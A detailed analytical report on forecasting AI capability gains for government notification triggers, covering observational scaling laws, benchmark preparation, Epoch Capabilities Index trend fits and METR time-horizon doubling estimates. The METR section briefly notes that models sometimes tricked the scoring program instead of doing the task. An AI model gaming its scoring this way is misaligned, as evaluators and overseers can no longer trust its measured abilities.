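The largest BLOOM model used 3.9 × 10²³ operations in training, and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 model used 3.4 × 10²³. BLOOM's weighted scores add up to 2.45. Subtracting 4.77 leaves −2.32, which corresponds to a predicted GSM8K score of 9%. Qwen1.5's weighted scores add up to 5.34, which leaves 0.57 after the same subtraction and corresponds to a predicted score of 64%.

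The same calculation for a smaller model in each family shows how the families differ. The last column gives the compute at which a Llama 2 model would have the same predicted score.

| Model | Compute used | Predicted GSM8K score | Equivalent Llama 2 compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, 7.1 billion parameters | 1.5 × 10²² | 5% | 1.9 × 10²² |
| BLOOM, 176 billion parameters | 3.9 × 10²³ | 9% | 3.7 × 10²² |
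| Qwen1.5, 1.8 billion parameters | 2.6 × 10²² | 18% | 9.4 × 10²² |
| Qwen1.5, 14 billion parameters | 3.4 × 10²³ | 64% | 9.8 × 10²³ |

The larger BLOOM model used 27 times as much compute as the smaller one, for a predicted gain of four points. In the Qwen1.5 family, 13 times as much compute gave a gain of 46 points. A compute trend line fitted to BLOOM would have predicted about 9% for the larger Qwen1.5 model, making 64% look like a huge surprise, whereas a prediction based on that model's scores on the other tests would have been 64%.

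### Predictions for hidden models

In their main test, Ruan and colleagues fitted the formulas to the 47 models with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2, then predicted the scores of the 30 larger models. The four tasks came from Jason Wei and colleagues' list of emergent abilities: unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication. For the two arithmetic tasks, they lowered the compute limit to a quarter of that level because too many of the smaller models were already close to perfect.

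Predictions from the three components had much lower errors than predictions from compute or model size. The result did not depend much on the share of models hidden. As that share varied from 60% to 5%, the components gave a much lower overall error in seven of eight set-ups.

Compute gave reasonable forecasts in one case, the average score across BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. This was probably because the target was an average. The components also did less well on an added task, transliteration into the phonetic alphabet, possibly because none of the input tests measured a related skill.

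Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, ran an independent comparison on 4,395 models from a public leaderboard. Kearns hid one of 19 BIG-Bench Hard tasks at a time and predicted scores on it from the other 18. The average squared error, on a transformed scale, was 1.47 for the component method and 3.56 for a prediction from model size alone, and the component method was better on all 19 tasks. The component method's errors ranged from 0.09 on questions about a table of penguins to 10.09 on a task about sequences of events, an ability that Kearns found mostly in the largest models. This is a problem for a notification rule, which needs to forecast the abilities that only the largest models have.

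Kearns also found that the first component correlates with model size (R² of 0.53 in a typical run), even though size is not an input to the method. Part of the method's success therefore comes from recovering a model's scale from its scores.

### GPT-4 as an agent

Ruan and colleagues also predicted how well models would do on agent tasks, in which an AI system takes actions over many steps. They hid the top 10% of models on each of two collections of these tasks, which removed GPT-4 and Claude 2 from AgentBench and GPT-4 from AgentBoard. They fitted the curve to the weaker models and used it to predict the hidden models' agent scores from their scores on ordinary tests such as MMLU and HumanEval. The predictions were accurate, although the hidden models scored more than 10% above any model in the fit. HumanEval, a programming test, had the largest weight on both collections, 2.63 on AgentBench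 and 3.36 on AgentBoard.

Nobody can compare these predictions with compute-only ones, because OpenAI and Anthropic have not published the training compute of the two models. The hidden set was also tiny. When Ruan and colleagues instead hid the top 20% of models on AgentBench, the curve somewhat underestimated the hidden models. A trigger based on that curve would have counted the gap between predicted and actual performance as unexpected capability.

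Most of the ordinary test scores for GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from the developers' own publications, and developers don't all run a test the same way, so these inputs also need care.

Ruan and colleagues also published their fitted formulas as forecasts in May 2024, then checked them against 20 models released by 1 September that year, including Llama 3.1 405B. The predictions for the emergent tasks held up. The prediction for GSM8K without worked solutions was somewhat off but still better than the one from compute. The check included no reasoning models, because OpenAI released the first ones later that month.

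### Preparing for the test

The apparent efficiency in the first formula might instead be the effect of training on the test task, which Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) studied in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. The developer adds material similar to the test to its training data, such as text rewritten as questions and answers, or chooses its data mix by checking which one raises benchmark scores. Neither involves leaking the test questions into the training data.

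"Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence" compares 56 base models on MMLU and GSM8K. For the same compute, models trained after November 2023 scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older ones. The difference became small and was no longer statistically significant after every model received the same extra training (about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K). When only older models received the extra training, a gap of about the original size appeared between them and copies without it.

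Another of their experiments suggests that memorised questions are an unlikely explanation. On ARC and HellaSwag, the newer models had no advantage under the usual scoring, which compares the probabilities of possible answers without listing them in the prompt. When the researchers listed the answers as options A to D, the newer models scored much higher than the older ones on the same questions, because they had become better at multiple-choice tests.

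Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that Qwen1.5's developers included instruction data in its pretraining. Before the extra training, Qwen1.5 looked far better for its compute than Llama 2 or Pythia, an open research family whose models scored no better than chance. Afterwards, all three families followed nearly the same line. They suggest that this kind of preparation may be the main reason families differ in the efficiency that Ruan and colleagues describe.

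The effect on an observational scaling law depends on what a developer prepared the model for. If it prepared the model for the input tests but not for the hard task, the formula's prediction will be too high and can hide a real gain on the hard task. If it prepared the model mainly for the hard task, the model will appear to have made a jump. A government might reasonably want to know about that jump anyway, since the model can now do the task, but it would be little evidence about the model's other abilities.

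The extra training took very little compute compared with pretraining, yet some older models that had scored at chance gained more than ten points. So a model that is weak on a dangerous task today may need only a little extra training to become much better at it. A regulator could adjust for this by giving each model the same task-specific training before measuring it, but would need access to the model and suitable training data, which can be expensive or unavailable.

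### Abilities that no model has yet

Fitting a curve to a hard task requires models with different scores on it. If every model is guessing, any β fits equally well. Ruan and colleagues could forecast some sharp rises, but only because they had models that already scored slightly above chance. Their forecasts were more uncertain where very few models were above chance, as with the Persian questions. When they moved to newer, harder tests, they dropped two on which open models had made too little progress and had to include larger models in the fit for two others.

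Extra training partly gets around this problem. As Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues trained older models on more multiple-choice questions, the compute at which models first rose above chance on MMLU fell from about 10²² operations to 6 × 10²⁰, and the share of variation in scores explained by compute rose from 63% to 95%. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) uses the same idea to forecast where an ability will appear without task-specific training, based on how weak models respond to that training. For hacking or biology, this would mean training models in the dangerous skill, which a developer or a government laboratory could do but most outsiders could not.

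### New ways of training and using models

The fitted constants also depend on how people use the models. The published formulas for GSM8K predict that the larger Qwen1.5 model will score 16% without worked solutions in the prompt and 64% with them. The weight on MMLU is 1.53 in the formula without worked solutions and 5.03 in the formula with them. A forecaster couldn't have derived one weight from the other, and so needs results from models that people have already tested in the new way.

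Ruan and colleagues fitted curves mainly for simple prompting and left extra training and heavier use of compute per answer to future work. Both are now central to frontier models. Because training has changed, a formula fitted before reasoning models existed may no longer describe how MMLU and HumanEval scores relate to performance on harder tasks.

The input tests also saturate. GPT-4 already scored 96% on ARC and 95% on HellaSwag. To keep the baseline working, forecasters would have to replace the input tests regularly and refit every curve that depends on them.

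### Estimates from compute, checked on later models

*Prescriptive Scaling* (Zhang and colleagues, February 2026) uses data from existing models, but its input is again pretraining compute. For a given amount of compute, it estimates a boundary below which 98% of open models should score, without needing any scores from the new model. At 10²⁴ operations, for example, the boundary is 83% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, and 42% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

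Zhang and colleagues used the 98th percentile instead of the best score because a single result can be an outlier. One model built on a one-billion-parameter Llama base, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 83% on BIG-Bench Hard, while the next best model on that base scored 36%. The researchers did not investigate the cause, but a trigger based on the highest score would have gone off.

Their first checks on later releases used models from a public leaderboard up to March 2025. Averaged over the six tests, the share of newer models under the boundary was off by 2.2 percentage points. A boundary that ignored compute and used one fixed score per test was off by 3.6 points. Compute helped, but most of the accuracy came from knowing what recent models could do on the test. The comparison covered only compute levels that the older and newer models shared, while a new frontier model often uses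 more compute than any before it.

They later evaluated more than a thousand open models that were missing from the leaderboard, with releases up to March 2026. On most tests, the best of these models still scored below the old boundaries. The main exceptions were high-compute models in competition mathematics, where release date mattered far more than size. They estimate that the attainable score there for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% among the earliest models in the data to 94% among the latest. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it rose from 15% to 52%.

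Compute predicted scores even less consistently across benchmarks for frontier models, which are fewer and mostly closed. GPQA scores rose clearly with compute, but scores on competition mathematics and on a mock version of the AIME, an American mathematics contest, showed no pattern. Compute therefore could not have provided a useful baseline for frontier models' mathematics scores.

### Out of line with what?

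Observational scaling laws are most useful for checking one ability against the others. Abilities still tend to move together at the frontier. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) finds that a single component accounts for 79.4% of the variation in frontier models' scores, about the same as Ruan and colleagues found among open models in 2024. A model whose hacking score is far above what its other scores imply is therefore unusual, and a government can ask about that specific gap.

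Zhang and colleagues used models' scores on MATH-500, an older test, to predict their scores on the 2025 AIME, then checked whether models released after the contest's questions became public beat those predictions. Among 90 models, they found a small upward shift that chance could explain (p = 0.15). The same regression, with a hacking test in place of the AIME, could be used to test whether models' hacking ability had advanced further than their other abilities.

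The check cannot show that a whole model has arrived early, because the formula calculates the expected score from the new model's own scores and contains no date. Suppose the best model in the world has the test scores of the smaller Qwen1.5 model in the table, and a month later a developer releases one with the scores of the larger. The formula predicts 64% on GSM8K for the new model. If it scores 64%, the gap is zero and nothing looks unusual, although the best result has gone from 18% to 64% in a month.

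Conversely, a model that is on schedule overall can show a large gap on one task because its developer concentrated on that task. A gap above an observational scaling law therefore cannot be converted directly into months ahead of trend. To convert it, a forecaster would have to use as inputs the scores that the trend predicted for the release date instead of the scores the model achieved, and that requires the input scores to follow a steady trend.

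Developers could also manipulate the inputs, since higher scores on the ordinary tests raise the expected score on the test of the dangerous capability and shrink the gap between expected and actual scores. Even developers who don't intend to evade the rule have commercial reasons to prepare their models for well-known tests, which would bias the method towards missing surprises. A regulator could reduce this bias by keeping some of the input tests private and running them itself.

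## How steady are the trends in combined benchmark scores?

A curve of capability against release date can show whether a model as a whole is ahead of the trend, but only if the measure stays useful for years. Epoch AI finds that single benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years.

The mock AIME, a mathematics test, is a typical case. GPT-4 solved 1% of it in March 2023, and by June 2024 the best models were still at 7%. GPT-5 solved 91% in August 2025. A line through the first 15 months would have predicted about 13% for GPT-5, and a line through the next 14 months would have passed 100% within two months of GPT-5's release, so neither would have been a usable baseline.

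GPT-5 scored only 27% on FrontierMath. By then, GSM8K, a much easier test, was useless for comparing frontier models, since GPT-4 had scored 92% on it. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines tests like these so that each one measures the models it suits.

### How the index joins its tests

The method comes from educational testing, where it is known as item response theory. Examiners use it to compare students who sat different papers. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, applies it to AI models, and by June 2026 Epoch AI was combining 41 benchmarks this way. One formula links a model to a test:

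expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability (its index score). D is the test's difficulty, the capability at which a model should score 50%. The steepness α sets how quickly scores rise around that point. The two-parameter model is named for D and α.

Epoch AI illustrates the formula with WeirdML, the coding test, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but α is 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. A model with an index score of 150 is 4.6 points above that difficulty. On WeirdML the exponent is 0.08 × 4.6, or 0.37, which gives an expected score of 59%. On ARC-AGI the exponent is 0.97, which gives 72%. A model at 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI.

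Epoch AI estimates capability by working backwards from scores. A model that scores 72% on ARC-AGI has odds of 0.72 ÷ 0.28, whose natural logarithm is 0.94. Dividing by 0.21 and adding 145.4 gives a capability of 149.9. If luck raised the score to 77%, the estimate would rise by 1.3 points, or about a month of progress at 14 points a year. A lucky rise from 59% to 64% on WeirdML would add 2.6 points, or more than two months, because a test with a gentler slope separates models less well. Even a steep test becomes unreliable near the ceiling. The difference between 95% and 98% on ARC-AGI corresponds to 4.5 points, or nearly four months. Epoch AI therefore includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%.

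The real fit estimates every model's capability and every test's difficulty and steepness together, from the scores alone. This works because many models have taken several of the same tests. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which makes one point a twentieth of the gap between them.

Combining benchmarks into a single score makes sense only if they broadly agree, and they do. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs, and 0.68 even between benchmarks from different categories. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* splits the score into four skills, partly because a single scale of difficulty cannot represent tests that are trivial for people but hard for models. A high index score also doesn't guarantee good work. In November 2026, Hong tested six models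 on tasks from Epoch AI's own work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

Because the scores are fitted together, new results can change the scores of old models. With data up to December 2025, Epoch AI put Gemini 3 Pro ahead of GPT-5.2 by 2.0 points. In its September 2026 data, GPT-5.2 is ahead by 0.3. That swing equals about two months of progress, though neither model had changed. Epoch AI has also changed its statistical method since September. A trigger tied to the live index could therefore fire, or stop firing, because of a revision.

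### The change of slope in 2024

The frontier of the index has not risen at a constant rate. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* covers 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, of which 17 set a new record. Epoch AI fitted two straight segments that meet at a breakpoint, tried 5,000 dates for the breakpoint, and kept the one with the smallest errors, 8 April 2024. The frontier rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it, 1.85 times as fast.

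A line with two segments always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch AI used two standard measures that penalise extra parameters. Both favoured the bent line, by factors of 13.5 and 5.7. Across 2,000 random resamples of the data, one measure favoured it about 90% of the time and the other about 80%. This is good evidence of an acceleration, but its size is uncertain and could be anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold. The 90% interval is 6 to 11 points a year for the earlier slope and 13 to 18 for the later one.

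The date of the change is even less certain. Its interval runs from March 2023 to 19 August 2024, ending about three weeks before OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which are the usual explanation for the change. The interval probably ends this early because the two segments are required to meet. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models are 4.7 points apart on the day the first reasoning models came out. A single line that cannot jump has to start climbing before that day to reach the higher level.

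Fitting separate lines also changes the slopes, to 6 and 14 points a year instead of 8.3 and 15.5. The older analysis includes models from before 2023, whose scores are much less certain.

### Eight curves tested on later models

The bent line had fit better than a single straight line, but that was the only alternative tested. Growth that speeds up smoothly could produce a similar bend, so Epoch AI's April 2026 study compared eight curves. They are listed here from slowest to fastest implied growth, where t is the number of years since the first model in the data.

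| Curve | Formula | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | Constant progress |
| Reasoning split | Separate a and b for each group | A jump and a new slope with reasoning models |
| Bent line | One or two segments | At most one break, at a date the data determine |
| Log-augmented | a + t(b + c ln t) | Slight acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Acceleration set by p |
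| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Gains that grow by a constant factor |
| Hyperbolic | a + b ÷ (t₀ − t) | An infinite score at a finite date |

Epoch AI fitted them to four measures of capability. The first was the index, extended back to March 2022 by adding GPT-3.5. The second was the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon. Epoch AI built the third from individual questions on several mathematics tests, using the same two-parameter formula, and the fourth from WeirdML V2. It first corrected the WeirdML scores for guessing and for questions on which a perfect score is impossible. For example, if guessing earned 20% and the highest possible score were 90%, a raw score of 55% would count as 50%.

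The backtests used an expanding window. For the index, Epoch AI fitted each curve to the data up to June 2024, predicted everything later, then added one more model to the fitted data and repeated the process. It measured accuracy by root-mean-square error, which gives large misses more weight. It recorded errors for the next model and for horizons of three, six, nine and twelve months, and had chosen the six-month horizon beforehand as the main test.

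The choice of models could also have affected the result, so Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways and reached the same broad conclusions each time. One version used only models that set a record on release, and another used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two tracked the best available score day by day, so that a burst of releases would not look like faster progress.

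The reasoning split led on every measure except WeirdML, but Epoch AI also tested how stable the ranking was by leaving out one model, or one block of days, at a time. Any curve that beat the winner in at least 5% of these trials stayed on the list of best performers. On each of the three accelerating measures, several other curves with faster-than-linear growth also did well, so Epoch AI concluded it could not determine a precise growth rate.

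The tests provide less evidence than their number suggests, because the expanding windows overlap heavily and there were only 22 months of index data to predict, from June 2024 to April 2026. That is fewer than four separate six-month periods. The best-performing curve also depends on hindsight, since nobody could have fitted its second line until reasoning models existed and someone had decided to treat them as a separate group. Its record shows how well a forecaster could do after recognising the break.

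### The errors in points and months

The size of such errors can be calculated from the scores Epoch AI published in September 2026. A straight line through the first six record-setting reasoning models, from o1-mini to GPT-5, rises by 14.0 points a year. The table compares the line's predictions with the scores of the next seven record-setters.

| Model | Release | Predicted | Actual | Months ahead of line |
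|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 152.6 | 150.3 | −2.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.2 | 153.1 | −1.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 155.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 157.3 | 156.2 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.3 | 158.6 | +0.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 160.2 | 161.7 | +1.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.1 | 162.5 | +0.4 |

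The typical error is 1.2 points, or about one month. Adding the seven later models to the fit barely changes the slope, which becomes 14.2. By this measure, the trend was very steady from September 2024 to June 2026. However, these errors are somewhat smaller than those of a real forecast would have been, because later results had already helped set the earlier models' scores.

A forecaster working in June 2024 would have done far worse. A line through the five record-setters from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet rises by only 2.3 points a year, because GPT-4 scored unusually high for its release date. In December 2024, OpenAI's o1 scored 12.9 points above that line. Starting the line with GPT-3.5, as Epoch AI did in April, steepens it to about 4 points a year but still leaves o1 more than 11 points above it. Measured in time, o1 was more than five years ahead of the first line and nearly three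 years ahead of the second. These gaps differ much more than the errors in points because a flatter line takes longer to rise by the same number of points.

Epoch AI's September analysis also gives 90% prediction intervals for the next record-setter. Epoch AI built them by refitting the line to 500 resampled versions of the index and adding the scatter of models around each line. For 12 November 2026, the line gives 168.0, with an interval from 164.5 to 174.1. A new record-setter would therefore have to be about five months ahead of trend to score above the interval, or three months behind to score below it.

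The interval around the older line, which covers non-reasoning models, reached 137.7 when o1-mini came out in September 2024. o1-mini scored 136.6, which was inside the interval. Three months later, o1 scored 142.7, above the interval's upper edge of 139.2. A trigger at the upper edge would have missed the break when the first reasoning models came out and fired on o1, even with an interval that Epoch AI calculated afterwards from data up to February 2025.

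### One model against four baselines

Curves that fit past scores almost equally well can give quite different expectations for the next model. Suppose a developer had released a model on 12 November 2026 that scored 172 on the index. The table compares that score with four curves fitted to Epoch AI's September scores. Two use only the 13 record-setting reasoning models, and two use all 18 record-setters since GPT-4. The typical miss is the usual distance between a curve and the scores it was fitted to.

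| Curve | Typical miss, in points | Expected score on 12 November | A model at 172 would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, reasoning models | 1.1 | 168.0 | 3.4 months ahead |
| Quadratic, reasoning models | 1.0 | 169.8 | 1.5 months ahead |
| Straight line, all record-setters | 3.0 | 166.9 | 4.5 months ahead |
| Quadratic, all record-setters | 2.2 | 173.7 | 0.9 months behind |

A trigger set at three months would fire under the two straight lines but not under the two quadratics. The data give some reason to reject the fits for all 18 models, whose errors are two or three times as large as those of the fits for reasoning models. They give almost no reason to choose between the straight line and the quadratic for reasoning models. By November 2027 those two fits would be 6.4 points apart, more than five months of progress at the straight line's rate.

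Recent growth does not settle the choice either, because the rate depends on which model you start from. The frontier rose at 18 points a year from GPT-5 Pro in October 2025 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, which looks like an acceleration. Measured from GPT-5, which came out only two months before GPT-5 Pro, it rose at 15 points a year.

An accelerating baseline counts future speed-ups as expected, so a government using one would receive no notifications even as progress kept accelerating. The hyperbolic curve is the extreme case, because its expected score goes to infinity as its final date approaches, and no model could exceed that. A straight line would instead produce a series of notifications during a lasting acceleration. For early warning, the straight line is the better default because a false alarm is easier to correct than a missed one, but whoever writes the rule has to make that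 choice openly. Choosing the curve with the smallest backtest error would let small differences decide, since several curves had nearly the same error.

### Where the leading models stand

Through the summer of 2026 the leading models stayed close to the trend line for reasoning models. The top four scores in Epoch AI's data of 1 September were 162.5 for Claude Fable 5, 161.7 for GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.6 for Claude Opus 5 and 161.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On their release dates, GPT-5.5 Pro was 1.3 months ahead of the line and Claude Fable 5 about half a month ahead. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both released in July, were about 1.8 months behind.

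No model in the data beat Claude Fable 5 after June, while the trend line kept rising by more than a point a month. By mid-August the best score was 2.0 points, or 1.7 months, below the line. That score is well within the prediction interval, and pauses are normal in a series that changes only when a model sets a new record. By November Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken the top two places. The line predicts a score of 168.8 for a model that sets a record on 3 December, with an interval from 165.2 to 175.0.

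The line is built only from record-setting models, so it describes the best model in the world at each date. A strong model from a developer slightly behind the leaders will usually fall below it. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, scored 157.3 and was about five months behind the line. It would have had to be far better than expected from Moonshot to set off a trigger based on this line.

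### Whether the size of a jump depends on the units

Measuring these gaps in index points assumes that a point means the same thing everywhere on the scale. Epoch AI says the scale is linear, so in theory a gain from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability supports such comparisons. A test can show that one model is better than another, but not by how much. A pupil who gets six questions right out of ten is probably better at mathematics than one who gets four, but it would be absurd to call that pupil 50% better.

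Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, scored 5.0 points above Claude Opus 4.5 on the index, an ordinary step given that Opus 4.5 had scored 5.5 points above Opus 4.1. Lewis points out that METR's 50% time horizon rose from 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 to 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. In minutes, that gain exceeds all the progress from the first computer to Opus 4.5, but it is only 1.3 doublings, which is unremarkable. A rule requiring notification of "a larger jump than usual" would therefore be triggered if the time horizon were measured in minutes, but not if it were measured in doublings.

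The index has an interval scale only because of the S-shaped formula that converts scores into capability. Under that formula, going from 50% to 73% on a given test is as large a gain as going from 73% to 88%. Under a straight-line conversion, the first gain would be about 1.5 times as large as the second. The two conversions fit the data about equally well. Lewis notes that in the paper behind the index, a straight-line version with cut-off ends explained 86.8% of the variation, and the S-shaped curve explained 86.4%.

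Lewis concedes that this matters little for the broad picture, because index scores correlate at about 0.97 with models' simple rank order. It matters more for a trigger, which depends on gaps of a few points between neighbouring models.

He worries more that the tests change along with the models. Benchmark makers design tests to separate the models of their day, and since 2024 they have released many tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are good at. He estimates that the newer tests are about 1.5 times as steep as the older ones, or about twice as steep without a statistical correction that Epoch AI applied at the time. Part of the 2024 acceleration could therefore come from a change in what the index measures. WeirdML, a single, gently sloping test, showed no acceleration, which is consistent with this explanation. Lewis also suspects that METR's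 tasks changed in a similar way, so the agreement between the index and time horizons may be weaker evidence than it looks.

He calls his own case far from conclusive, which seems right, because the tests would also look steeper if capability had truly accelerated and the index had recorded it correctly. WeirdML's limits on attempts and tools could also explain its steady trend. His account still weakens the April study in one respect, since agreement among three measures is weaker evidence if all three changed their tests at about the same time.

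One reply is to measure in time instead of capability units. Months ahead of trend compares a model with the dates on which other models reached the same level, and stretching or squeezing the scale affects both sides equally. This works very well for a model behind the frontier. Kimi K3 scored 157.3 in July 2026, and the first model to beat that score was GPT-5.4 Pro, 4.4 months earlier. Any rescaling that keeps the models in the same order gives the same 4.4 months, though the uncertainty in Kimi K3's own score widens the figure to about three to seven months.

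The reply fails for the models that a notification trigger is meant to catch. When a model sets a new record, no earlier model has reached its score, so the date for comparison has to come from extending the trend into the future. Using months therefore replaces the arbitrary choice of a unit with an arbitrary choice of a curve, because a trend that is straight in one unit is curved in another. Time horizons are the clearest example, since they rise in a roughly straight line in doublings and very steeply in minutes. The same problem appears within a single index, where one model could be 4.5 months ahead or 0.9 months behind, depending on which of the four baselines above is used.

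This matters more the further the trend has to be extended. For a record one month ahead of the trend, nearly every reasonable curve fitted to recent data gives a similar answer, because all of them are nearly straight over a month. For a record a year ahead, the answer depends mostly on which curve is chosen. The calendar measure is therefore most reliable for small gaps, which could easily be noise, and least reliable for the large gaps that governments would most want to know about. When a gap is large, we can be much more confident that the model is far ahead than in any estimate of how far.

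The calendar measure cannot correct for changes in the tests. A new set of coding tests that favours one developer's models can change which model ranks first, and rescaling the scores cannot undo a change in ranking. The calendar measure also depends on release dates, which developers control. A model could be exactly on trend at release even though its developer had finished it six months earlier.

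## How reliable is the doubling of task time horizons?

METR measures time horizons in hours of human work, which are meaningful on their own, unlike points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since March 2025, it has reported that the horizons of frontier models double at a steady rate. A notification trigger based on this trend needs both its slope and the new model's horizon. People who have reanalysed METR's data mostly confirm the slope, but the horizons of the newest models became very uncertain during 2026 because METR was running out of tasks long enough to measure them.

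### How METR measures a horizon

METR's TH1.1 suite, released in January 2026, has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, and a program checks whether a solution passes. To find out how long a task takes a person, METR pays contractors with an average of about five years of relevant experience to complete it as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person succeeds in two hours and another in eight, the task length is four hours.

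*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no usable human times for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

To test a model, METR connects it to software that lets it use tools, adjusts the set-up on a small group of practice tasks, and then runs the model on each task in the suite, usually six to eight times. Reviewers check for runs in which the model tricked the scoring program instead of doing the task, and rescore them. The process takes at least one to two weeks.

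METR then fits a curve to each model's passes and failures:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The constant h is the 50% horizon, since p is one half when t equals h. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon at any success rate p:

horizon at p = h × (1 ÷ p − 1)^(1 ÷ β)

At 80%, the term in brackets is one quarter. Some tasks are close variants of one another, so METR sorts the suite into about 80 families and gives each task in a large family less weight.

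METR gets its error bars from a bootstrap, which repeats the analysis on random resamples of the data. Each resample draws task families, then tasks within them, then attempts at each task. The spread of the resulting horizons shows how much they depend on which tasks and attempts are in the data. METR fits a straight line to the horizons on a logarithmic scale to get the doubling time.

### A worked example

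METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at 11 hours 59 minutes, or 719 minutes. Its 80% horizon was about 70 minutes, which corresponds to a slope of about 0.6:

719 × (1 ÷ 4)^(1 ÷ 0.6) = 71 minutes

With these two constants, the curve predicts 91% success on 15-minute tasks, 82% on one-hour tasks, 56% on eight-hour tasks and 37% on 30-hour tasks, the upper limit of the suite. By this estimate, the suite had no tasks that Opus 4.6 would almost always fail, and only the assumed formula determines the curve beyond 30 hours.

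A model's 50% horizon depends mostly on which tasks it can do, and much less on its luck on a given attempt. METR found that GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across the data. They found that 83% of the sets of repeated attempts were all passes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent. Running a model more times on the same tasks therefore adds little information, and only new tasks narrow the error bars much.

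### Changing estimates of the doubling time

In March 2025, METR first estimated that task time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, it added 73 tasks to its test suite, removed 15 and revised 53, and switched from its own testing software to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. METR then compared the doubling times on the old suite, TH1, and the new one.

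| Models included | TH1 (170 tasks) | TH1.1 (228 tasks) | Growth per year on TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| From 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) | 7-fold |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The top row hardly tests the new tasks, because METR did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and kept their old scores.

Adding new tasks to METR's test suite made recent progress look about a quarter faster. The estimated time horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. METR says this is probably because the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and it had no rigid rule for choosing them.

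The choice of period matters even more. On the same tasks, the doubling time since 2019 is more than twice the doubling time since 2024, so the same gap above the trend line would equal more than twice as many months of progress. Estimates for short periods also rest on few models. Only 14 had TH1.1 scores in January, and 11 of those were at the frontier when they came out. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025), published in August, put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. METR's January estimate for the whole period since 2024, on the same older suite, was 109 days, shorter than the August figures for both 2024 and 2025. Part of the difference probably comes from strong models released that autumn.

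The testing software made a smaller difference. METR measured five models on the TH1 tasks in both the old and new software. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. These differences are within the error bars, but at a doubling time of 131 days, the change for Sonnet 4.5 equals almost two months of progress.

In November 2026 METR published results from a new suite, TH2, with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months (110 days), which is between the TH1.1 figures for models since 2023 and since 2024. It also says recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The faster recent trend therefore held after a large change of tasks, which is better evidence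 for it than any of the earlier fits.

### What happens when the tasks run out

TH1.1 doubled the number of long tasks and narrowed the error bars for the best models of the time. The upper bound for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. Within weeks, the next Opus model was too capable for the suite to measure well. The table shows some TH1.1 estimates, with the width of each interval converted to months of progress at 131 days per doubling.

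| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Top ÷ bottom | Width in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min | 4.3 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 60 min | 32 to 106 min | 3.3 | 7 |
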